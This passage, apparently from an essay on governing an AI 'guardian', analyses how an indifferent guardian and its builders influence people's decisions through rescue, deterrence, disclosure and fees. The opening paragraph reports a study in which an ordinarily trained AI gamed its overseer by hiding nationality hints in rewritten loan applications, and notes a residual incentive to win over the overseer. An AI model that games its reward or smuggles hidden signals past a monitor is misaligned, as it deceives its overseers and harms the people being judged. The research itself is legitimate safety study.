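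*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that makes an AI indifferent to its later rewards. An overseer scores each step by how useful it seems for the future, without waiting to see the result. In one test, an AI rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected them from the rewritten text. An AI with ordinary training learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the rewritten text, but one trained with MONA did not. The hints returned when the overseer's score depended on actual loan decisions. The method also leaves the AI with an incentive to win over the overseer within a single step. This matters if voters or officials oversee a guardian, because the non-interference clause should protect their decisions too.

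### Existence effects under an indifferent guardian

Suppose a guardian is indifferent to whether the director in the rescue case runs her experiment. If an accident begins, the guardian rescues her, because preventing accidents is its job and she has already made her decision. She expects this, so she proceeds. Compared with announced inaction, the guardian's influence on her is still 1. This influence results from the builders' decision to create a guardian that rescues people and to tell them about it, which indifference in the guardian's later choices can't undo.

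Indifference can stop a guardian from reducing its existence effects. A guardian that wanted to discourage recklessness could announce that it would rescue only one laboratory in ten. That rate is below the director's threshold of 0.2, so she would decline if she believed the announcement. An indifferent guardian has no reason to make it. Similarly, an indifferent adviser has no reason to urge the council to keep its engineers, because the advice would work only by changing the council's decision.

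In the deterrence case, a guardian that is indifferent to its influence on the team still blocks forbidden projects because blocking stops them, so the team still stays away. But a guardian that would rather let a project finish than use force can deter the team only by committing in advance to block it. An indifferent guardian has no reason to make that commitment, because its purpose would be to change the team's decision. The builders would have to make the commitment instead.

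The builders are in much the same position as the butler. People will plan around whatever guardian the builders announce, and the builders can foresee some of those plans. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that developers and platform operators can shape an AI agent's behaviour through default settings and commercial incentives, and that design choices that seem routine can create hidden influence. A rule about the guardian's reasons wouldn't cover its builders' reasons, so a charter would need separate rules for what the builders choose and what they have to disclose.

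One of their choices is how visible to make the guardian's work. Once people know that a guardian exists, hiding its activity leaves them to guess what it is doing. The chemist gave up her harmless research because she feared a 1% chance of a mistaken shutdown. If the guardian's published records showed an error rate of 0.1%, her expected loss would fall from 3 to 0.3, below the research's value to her of 2, and she would order the reagent. Publishing the records wouldn't help if she disliked being watched, and publishing details of how the guardian detects weapons could help people evade it.

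Published commitments can also change what people expect to gain from relying on the guardian. Suppose its builders announce that every rescued laboratory must pay a fee equal to the loss it avoided. The director would then pay 100 after a rescue, so proceeding would be worth 8 − 0.1 × 100 = −2 to her. She would decline, as she would without a guardian, and the guardian would still rescue anyone who went ahead. The fee wouldn't deter a director who couldn't pay it, and somebody would have to estimate the loss each rescue avoided.

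The builders could limit which questions the adviser answers. It might check designs only for cities that employ an engineer to review its answers, which would give councils a reason to keep at least one. The limit would itself influence hiring, and it could leave a city without help when a bridge was about to fail. If the adviser made exceptions for emergencies, some councils would close their departments and rely on the exceptions. The builders could publish the proposed limit before the adviser starts work and ask cities to comment while they still have engineers to advise them.
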